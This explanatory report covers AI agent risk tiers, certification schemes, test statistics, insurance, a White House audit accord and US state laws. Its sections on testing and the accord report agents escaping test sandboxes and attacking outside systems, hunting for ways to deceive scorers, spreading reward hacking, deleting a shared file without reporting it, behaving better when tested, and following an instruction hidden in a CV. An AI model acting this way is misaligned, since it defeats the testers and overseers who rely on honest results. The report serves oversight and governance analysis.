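All these schemes treat human approval as a safeguard, but the engineer who approved requests within four seconds provided little protection. In the loss calculation, careful approval cut the operations agent's expected loss to $20,000. If a tired engineer missed 90% of the harmful actions instead of 2%, the expected loss would rise to $900,000, but the agent would stay at level 4.

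Feng and colleagues raise this as an open question. They also warn that an agent with its own goals could take advantage of a bored user to get risky actions approved. IMDA offers more practical suggestions, such as keeping requests short, showing the risk clearly and asking for a written reason before someone approves a high-risk action. Companies can also track how quickly people respond and how often they refuse.

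A low refusal rate might mean either that the engineer isn't reading the requests or that the agent rarely makes a bad one. The company could find out which by occasionally inserting a harmless request that she ought to refuse.

Asking users for permission less often also helps. The coding agent from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, can read files freely but needs permission to edit them or run a new command. It explains complicated commands in plain language. If a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks suspicious, the agent has to ask again.

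A level 4 agent may have to recognise for itself which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Koch and Wellbrock cite a study in which leading models without special safeguards identified fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. If the operations agent flagged 60% of its harmful actions, even a careful engineer would reduce the expected loss only to about $412,000, because she would never see the rest. Newer models may do better, but a fixed rule requiring approval for all permission changes doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

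### Groups of low-tier agents

Grading agents separately can also miss what they can do together. Suppose the employer splits the recruitment agent in two. One agent reads CVs and writes summaries but cannot contact anyone outside the company. The other sends emails but has no access to applicants' files. Each looks fairly safe. Then an applicant hides an instruction in a CV. The first agent follows it and copies other people's details into a summary, which the second agent emails to the applicant.

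Under ARC, a group of agents takes the tier of its highest-rated member. This prevents a company from hiding a dangerous agent among harmless ones, but a group of only low-tier agents still gets a low tier. Liu and colleagues plan to extend their framework to cover groups more fully.

Zheng and colleagues take the better approach of grading the whole system. In ExxonMobil's data repair system, each specialised agent is only C3, but the company rates the system C4 because together the agents can find a gap, work out its cause and start the repair. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile also calls for testing agents together, since an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm in a group.

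The employer could list everything the two recruitment agents can reach between them and grade the risk of that combined access. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through a system. The map would show a path from an applicant's CV to an outgoing email, and the employer could put a check on that path.

This only works while one company can see the whole group. If the calendar agent belongs to another supplier, neither company may have a full list of what the two agents can do together. IMDA accepts that such interactions are harder to test. In its case study, the drug company MSD takes a cautious approach by keeping each supplier's agents inside that supplier's own software by default, so they can't act across the rest of MSD's systems. The employer could do the same with its calendar agent, but a recruiter might then have to copy the interview times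 across by hand.

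## AIUC-1 and STAR for AI: certificates that test the agent itself

Companies rarely try hard to find reasons to put their own agents in a higher tier, so a customer may want an independent assessment. Two private, voluntary schemes offer one. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that includes regular attempts to make the agent misbehave. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, mostly examines the security controls around an AI service. Both build partly on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF.

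### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, whereas ISO may leave a standard unchanged for five years.

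Some of AIUC-1's controls fill gaps in ISO/IEC 42001. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, they include logging an agent's actions, limiting its access to the data its task needs, and restricting unsafe tool calls. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company could justify giving its operations agent a permanent administrator's password, but would find that much harder under AIUC-1.

Other controls are looser. For example, a company can "implement or document" guardrails against the use of its AI in cyberattacks, so a written description may be enough. Zeltser therefore advises customers, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, to check what testing supports the safety and society controls.

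Certification starts with choosing which agents to assess, usually the riskiest first. AIUC's staff then look for gaps and help the company fix them. An accredited auditor collects evidence about the company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says most companies finish in four to eight weeks. Schellman also audited Anthropic for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

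Sensiba, another accredited auditor, describes reviewing the agent's live code, configuration and logs, then testing the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. The audit takes place yearly and the technical tests at least quarterly. A tester could hide an instruction in a log file and see whether the operations agent follows it, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might only ask whether the company had considered that attack.

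Certified companies include Intercom, which sells a customer service agent, and the automation company UiPath. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, was certified in November. In October, the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, began offering AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's general controls.

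### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Separate organisations do most of these jobs for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares AIUC's arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

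AIUC's help with fixing gaps probably makes agents safer, but it creates a further problem because AIUC then judges agents that its own staff helped to repair. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from selling this kind of advice on management systems.

As with ISO/IEC 42001, the customer needs to read the scope closely. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which ones to submit.

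Much of the favourable writing about AIUC-1 comes from people with a stake in it. Schellman and Sensiba sell the audits. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* discloses that its writer belongs to the consortium behind the standard. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* lists ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, as both a certificate holder and a technical contributor. These ties don't make the descriptions wrong, but customers should give more weight to the test results than to the praise.

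### STAR for AI and the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit that already ran STAR, a public registry of cloud companies' security claims. In October 2025 it launched STAR for AI, which is based on the AI Controls Matrix. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to the security assessor Coalfire. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has only 38 controls, and they are less specific about security.

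Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the matrix also assigns responsibility for controls to the cloud provider, the model provider, the companies that build services on the model, the customer, or several of these. An employer could use these assignments to decide whether it or the calendar agent's supplier must protect applicants' data after a handover.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes these levels:

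| Level | What the company does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, self-assessment | Answers a questionnaire on how it applies the matrix | No outside auditor |
| 1, Valid-AI-ted | Submits its answers for a score | Software |
| 2 | Adds the matrix to an ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 assessment | An independent assessor |

The Alliance uses the word "certification" even for a Level 1 listing that no outside auditor has checked, so a customer needs to ask which level a company has. The software score is also easy to overrate. In the cloud services version of Valid-AI-ted, members can resubmit their answers as often as they like, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing*. A company could therefore raise its score by rewording its answers.

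Level 2 is more demanding, but its first version relied heavily on existing work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* explains that a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a software score. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach Level 2, in November 2025, and the security company Andesite became the third in January 2026.

The Alliance's description of the levels doesn't mention regular attempts to make an agent misbehave. The registry now refers to AIUC-1 for that kind of testing. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that listed companies have been able to display an AIUC-1 badge since July. The Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so it has an interest in that scheme's success too.

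### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a tester runs the recruitment agent 300 times without a failure. The agent's true failure rate may be zero, but the test cannot show that. If the agent fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

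For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. The employer runs the agent 50,000 times a year, so the bound allows up to 500 failures a year. To lower that to 50, the tester would need about 3,000 clean runs.

The bound is an upper limit, so the agent's actual failure rate may be much lower. But the test is also easier to pass than it looks. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure, and would then fail about 50 times a year.

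Retakes weaken the result further. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has only a 5% chance of completing a 300-run test without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A useful test report would therefore include the number of runs and attempts as well as the result.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

The formula assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's real work. Hostile prompts usually don't, because testers design them to cause trouble, so the failure rate under attack is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. Test runs without failures on applications for call-centre jobs also don't show how the recruitment agent will treat applications from nurses.

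Four quarterly tests of 300 clean runs each would together lower the bound to about 0.25%, but only if nobody changed the model, prompt or tools in between. After a change of model, the earlier tests may provide little evidence about the new agent. Quarterly testing catches changes sooner than a yearly audit, but a supplier that switches models the day after a test could run the new one untested for three months.

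A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Even 30,000 clean runs would only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Testers can make scenarios look like normal work and compare the results with logs from real use, but neither method is certain to expose a difference in behaviour.

Some agents interfere with the test itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the sealed environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the software that scored them.

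Even a test run honestly can miss failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. If a monitor caught only 80% of failures, 300 runs with no detected failures would still allow a true failure rate of about 1.2%.

The assumption of independence is weakest for groups of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

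Having an AI reviewer reject a teammate's attempt to cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated afterward. A tester would learn almost nothing about this risk from three hundred clean runs of one agent working alone. If the company ran fifty operations agents with a shared record of their work, the tester would have to test all fifty together, and one bad example in the record could matter more than the average failure rate.

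### Gray Swan's results and the choice of model

A certificate for an agent depends heavily on the agent's model. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results that Faisal and Gray Swan report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
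|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The operations agent does this kind of work every night.

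Suppose a supplier certified the operations agent with GPT-6.2 Astra and then switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money. The product could keep its name and certificate until the next test, even though its cheating rate on these scenarios would be 78 times as high. This is a good reason to tie a certificate to an exact model version, as Feng and colleagues propose for their autonomy certificates.

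Models from the same developer can cheat at very different rates, so the developer's name can't stand in for the version. Google's models appear near both ends of the table, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. General ability isn't a reliable guide either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's finding that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

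Small differences in the table deserve less attention because the 95% intervals are wide. The reported interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, which matters a great deal for an agent that reads log files or CVs.

The scenarios tempt agents to cheat, so the 0.8% cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra may not apply to an agent's ordinary runs. A company still has to test its own agent with its own tools. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, including some that it ranks. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its data, so others can at least check its calculations.

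### Insurers as enforcers

AIUC answers the complaint about its many roles by pointing out that it also sells insurance. If it certifies a dangerous agent, it may have to pay for the damage. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with an AIUC founder and a Schellman auditor, argues that this gives the tester "skin in the game". An ordinary certification body risks its reputation and accreditation, but doesn't normally pay its clients' losses.

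Trout and colleagues point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Those insurers can't have had long records of electrical losses, so a lack of data need not stop insurers from requiring sensible precautions for AI agents, such as read-only access when an agent doesn't need to change anything.

The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. Its insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share risks, so others may pay much of a large claim. AIUC also receives certification income before claims arrive, and a young company that needs customers might care more about that income than about later claims.

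Insurers find it harder to price coverage for agents than to require precautions, because pricing depends on how often agents fail and what each failure costs, and public records are limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified user posts, and nobody knows how many runs went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

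Trout and colleagues accept that conventional loss models will lag behind the technology. They propose using performance test scores instead, and pooling insurers' incident data. This is sensible for common failures, but short tests will usually miss the rare and expensive ones, just as an auditor's sample does.

Losses may also come all at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the agents fail independently, claims should exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If they all use one model and always fail together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

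Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such risks for now, including losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. This is prudent for insurers, but it removes their incentive to police one of the largest shared risks. Most existing cover for agents also gives them little incentive, because it falls under general policies that insurers wrote and priced without considering agents. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

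Insurance could still help with the operations agent. An insurer that expects to pay for an outage or a leak of customer records has a reason to insist on narrow permissions and tested backups. The recruitment agent's mistakes often lead to no claim. An older applicant who never learns that an agent ranked her lower won't sue the employer, so the insurer pays nothing and has no financial reason to prevent the harm.

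## The White House Accord: outside auditors for six AI companies

AIUC-1 and STAR for AI assess the companies that sell agents and AI services, but a few developers supply the models inside most agents. Six such developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits for their frontier (most advanced) models. In the accord's title, "Super Intelligence" means AI.

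President Trump signed the accord with the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By December the White House was listing SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. The commitments fit on one page, with the signatures on a second. They create no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding.

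### The four layers

The text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports in detail, calls for "four layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
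- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses the same controls, monitoring and detection.
- **An independent committee of the board.** It receives reports from all of the others and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The clause about hacking is the most relevant to agents. Mascellino connects it to incidents the companies had disclosed. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

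In a hypothetical example, one of the six companies has a similar incident with a new model. Monitoring software detects that the model has logged in to a stranger's server and cuts the connection after six hours. The internal team finds that the software reads the logs only once per shift, and has engineers change it to read them continuously. The auditor then tests the software by planting 50 harmless but forbidden connections, and it detects 41. The board committee uses this result to decide whether there is still a problem.

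The accord sets no target catch rate, so it doesn't help the committee decide whether 82% is good enough. That rate would pass if the company's target were 80% and fail if it were 90%. Fifty trials are also too few to decide, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. The auditor would need about 630 trials to reduce the margin of error to three percentage points.

The layers may also miss the same problems. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each independently miss 20% of the problems that appear in the evidence they check. If every problem appears there, only 0.8% get past all three. But if all three rely on the same logs, and 15% of problems never appear in those logs, nearly 16% get past. An auditor who gathers some evidence directly is therefore more useful than one who only rereads the internal team's files.

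The board committee matters most when managers don't want to hear a warning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, a safety team in that position could go to the directors. How much this helps will depend on the directors, and at Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them.

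### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and agreed deadlines with the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
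|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

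The order of the deadlines is slightly odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could spend that month commenting on the draft standards, but it would then have to judge controls it helped design.

Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve, receive its first audit report in 2028 and still meet the deadline for hiring an auditor. The commitment on board reviews is the weakest, since the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting.

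### What the auditor checks, and who may be one

The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A company that chose to read its test logs once a quarter could pass this check even if a false police tip like the one from Anthropic's model went unnoticed for 72 days. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness, but it at least requires a company to assess its risks and justify its choice of controls.

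The companies have agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria. But the companies would then be writing the rules for their own audits, and a company with weak controls would have a reason to argue for lenient rules.

The accord also allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", whose work can be very different. An audit firm typically samples records and interviews staff to see whether people follow procedures, so it might miss a dangerous model at a well-run company. A technical evaluator typically tries to make the model misbehave, and might not notice that no one at the company checks the alarms.

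The head of an audit firm has made the most detailed public criticism of this part of the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the promise of outside assessment but objects that nothing defines who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers could still mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

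Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. She wants reports to state their scope, limits and any material findings. She also argues that neither technical skill nor audit experience is enough to assess every part of an AI system, and that smaller developers need a process they can afford.

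Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut on price by careless ones. Suppose a thorough audit takes 200 days of work and a superficial one takes 20. If both let a company announce that it has an auditor, the superficial firm can charge a tenth of the price, and the thorough one will struggle to find clients.

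Both firms would gain from the rules they want. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so a rule that favoured accreditation would give it an advantage over a research group that had never sought accreditation. It has also certified Anthropic against ISO/IEC 42001, and Desai's own proposal would require it to disclose that relationship if it became Anthropic's auditor under the accord. Their criticism is still right, because the accord does not define an auditor.

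### Payment, publication and bad findings

The accord does not specify who pays the auditor, so presumably each company will choose and pay its own, as with ISO/IEC 42001. The resulting conflict of interest could be worse than under that standard because there are only six clients. A firm that specialised in frontier audits might lose a sixth of its market if one difficult customer left, whereas an ordinary certification body can lose such a customer without much harm.

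Financial auditing offers a partial solution. In US listed companies, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, must appoint the auditor and set its pay. The accord already requires an independent committee, so the companies could give it the same job. They could also pay into a common fund whose administrator assigned their auditors, although they would have to trust that administrator.

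The accord also does not require a company to publish anything about its audits. The signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence, but the auditor's report goes to the board committee. A company could publish only favorable reports. Outsiders would learn something even from the auditor's name and the scope of its work, and publishing those would reveal few secrets.

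The accord requires a company to fix the problems an audit finds, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to delay a model's release or tell the government. Desai lets the developer decide whether a finding calls for more testing, a repair or limits on release. That discretion is normal for a consultant's report but weak for a safety audit, because a model with a serious flaw could stay in use while the company debated the repair. A company that did little about the results of an honest audit probably would not break ordinary laws against misleading customers or investors, though one that lied about having an audit might.

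### The case for voluntary commitments

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, a position the vice president defended on the day of the signing. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and has promised not to stifle the technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

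The best argument for a voluntary accord is probably speed. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing. The EU's duties for model developers took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission first proposed the AI Act. An accord is also easier to change than a law, which is useful when nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier model. Congress could see which checks work before making any of them compulsory, and the signatories accept that turning the measures into law may make sense over time.

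However, the commitment is voluntary, so a company can drop it when under pressure to release a model before its rivals, which is when it matters most. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have already let outside evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining them; and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings.

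| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Company's right to redact | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delays | None mentioned in the announcement's main terms | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

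Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to finding unexpected problems. Someone with an employee's access might notice that the instructions for an internal test allow a model to submit forms on real websites. An assessor with an agreed scope would see those instructions only if the scope included them. But OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, so one may catch what another misses. Anthropic also uses other evaluators, but they get less access and more limited rights to publish.

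Both companies can remove text from reports, and a reader cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. A simple remedy would be to let the evaluator state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. A long delay could do more damage than a redaction, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the company has replaced that model.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the resident examiners who work inside banks. The comparison fairly describes their access, but bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change. METR can publish its concerns but cannot require anyone to act on them.

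These arrangements go further than the accord on access and publication, but it is less clear whether they satisfy it. METR is an evaluator, which the accord's text allows, but the December commitment is to hire an "auditor". Testing a model and studying its behaviour is also not quite the same as checking whether all of a company's controls work.

### Graded levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that outsiders can tell whether an audit was a brief test or a deep investigation. Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes such audits. The levels grade how much confidence an audit justifies and are unrelated to the tiers that grade how risky an agent is.

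AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and take less on trust. AAL-4 is continuous and "deception-resilient", meaning its conclusions should hold even if the company tries to mislead the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

An AAL-1 auditor might spend a few weeks testing one model and reading the logs the company supplies. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the logs were complete and that the tested model was the one in use, and would have to keep checking. This would be expensive and intrusive, and may not yet be technically possible.

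An AAL-1 audit could satisfy the accord, and perhaps a weaker one could too. If each of the six companies published its auditor's level along with its name, customers could at least compare the audits. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond reading supplied documents, but that alone doesn't make its work deception-resilient.

But a high assurance level doesn't make up for an easy standard. In the example with the planted connections, an AAL-4 audit could show almost beyond doubt that the company had met its 80% target, but not that 80% was good enough.

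### What ISO and NIST documents could add

The six companies could fill some of the accord's gaps with documents that already exist:

| Open question | Document that could help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor check? | ISO/IEC 42001 for the company's processes, and the AI RMF for testing and monitoring | The company still sets its own limits |
| Who may be an auditor? | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 for auditors of management systems, and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories | None of them requires experience with frontier models |
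| Who pays? | None, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 has rules to limit conflicts of interest | The company can still choose and pay its auditor |
| What does the company publish? | ISO/IEC 17021-1, under which people can check a certificate's scope and status | Most findings stay confidential |
| What follows a bad finding? | ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets a deadline for serious failures and allows suspension of a certificate | Nobody has to delay or withdraw a model |

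The rules on auditors would be the easiest to adopt. The companies could agree to use only accredited firms to check their processes, and to bar any firm from auditing controls it helped design. ISO/IEC 17025 would be a better fit for groups that test models, because it covers a laboratory's competence, its impartiality and the validity of its results. Few AI evaluators are likely to be accredited under it yet, so the companies could not insist on it by 31 December.

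The ISO rules on publishing audit findings are weaker than the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed with their evaluators. If the accord's auditors followed only ISO/IEC 17021-1, outsiders might learn that a company had passed but not what the auditors found.

NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, could supply specific controls to stop models from entering other systems, such as limits on network connections from test environments. An auditor could check these fairly easily. For biological and chemical threats, the most relevant document is the draft from NIST's AI centre on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. The comment period for that draft closes three weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due.

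None of these documents specifies how much dangerous ability is too much, or how to show that a model is aligned. An auditor could use a test such as Gray Swan's measure of cheating, but under the accord the company would still decide whether a model that cheats in 4% of runs is fit for release.

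## Whether shared standards can unify compliance across jurisdictions

Suppose the employer uses the same recruitment agent to hire in Munich, Denver, Houston and Singapore, and wants to do its compliance work only once. How much of that work it can reuse depends on each document's scope and criteria for judging risk, and on who checks the result.

| Document | Legal force | What it governs | Basis for judging risk | Who checks | Coverage of agents |
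|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with a certificate | The organisation | The organisation's own criteria | A certification body that the organisation chooses | Nothing specific |
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary, no certificate | The process of managing risk | Likelihood and consequences in context | Nobody | One passing mention, in the Generative AI Profile |
| EU AI Act | Law | The AI system and the companies behind it | Mainly a list of purposes | Usually the provider, then public authorities | General definitions that include agents |
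| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | A company's use of agents | Severity and likelihood, including reach and reversibility | The company | The whole document |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary, with a certificate | The agent and the controls around it | A list of requirements, plus tests | An accredited auditor and AIUC | The whole standard |
| STAR for AI | Voluntary, with a public listing | The security of an AI service | A matrix of control objectives | Nobody outside, software or an independent assessor, depending on the level | Refers to AIUC-1 for tests |
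| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Six developers' frontier models | Each developer's own standards | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | A promise that models will not hack other systems |

The only law in the table has very little that is specific to agents, and the two documents written for agents are voluntary. A company that wants one programme for all its agents therefore has to combine different kinds of documents and track which voluntary ones have acquired some legal or commercial force.

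### How voluntary standards gain force

A government can require a standard when it buys products, as well as cite it in a law. Dhiman notes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. If a city's tender for recruitment software asks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier without one loses the contract even though no law required it. Companies can pass the same demand down a supply chain through private contracts. The employer might require a certificate from the recruitment agent's supplier, which might then require one from the supplier of the calendar agent. This can spread a standard quickly, but it favours large suppliers, because a small one may have to pay for an audit before it knows whether it will win any work.

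The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In 2002, Peru used this rule to successfully challenge an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. The regulation conflicted with an international food standard that allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a qualifying word.

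The rule is probably weaker for AI agents than for tinned fish, because the agreement covers goods and companies usually sell agents as online services. The agreement also deals mainly with product characteristics and production methods, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation runs itself. A government could also argue that a standard without performance thresholds is an ineffective way to protect job applicants from discrimination. The EU could use that argument to defend writing its own quality management standard for the AI Act.

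### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* offers companies a legal benefit for following a standard. The act bans a short list of uses of AI, including unlawful discrimination. The state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. After that, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable.

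However, the company is not liable if it discovered the violation in certain ways, such as through outside feedback or adversarial testing. An internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework.

This defence is narrower than a general defence for users of the AI RMF. The AI RMF would presumably qualify as another recognised framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 might too, but following either would not help a company that never looked for the problem. It is also unclear how a company can substantially comply with the Profile, since all 212 of its actions are suggestions. The Profile barely covers agents, so a company could follow it closely and still give an agent far too much access.

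The defence would rarely matter for the recruitment agent. The Texas act bans AI that a company develops or deploys with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group is not enough to prove intent. If the agent ranks older applicants lower and nobody meant it to, the employer has probably not broken this act and would not need the defence, although other discrimination laws may still apply. The records would still be useful in an investigation, because the attorney general can ask for a company's performance measures, the system's known limitations and a description of how people oversee it.

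The version of Colorado's 2024 act that the Colorado General Assembly (2024) considered gave a company a defence if it found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001. The company could instead use an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general designated. The codified version quoted by IRMI, an insurance publisher, has the same "and", so a company that relied on the two named documents apparently needed both. The act also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), users of high-risk systems could demonstrate that care with a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF.

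Colorado would have accepted an impact assessment that a company had done under another applicable law, if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. The employer could then have assessed its recruitment agent once and used the same document under both laws.

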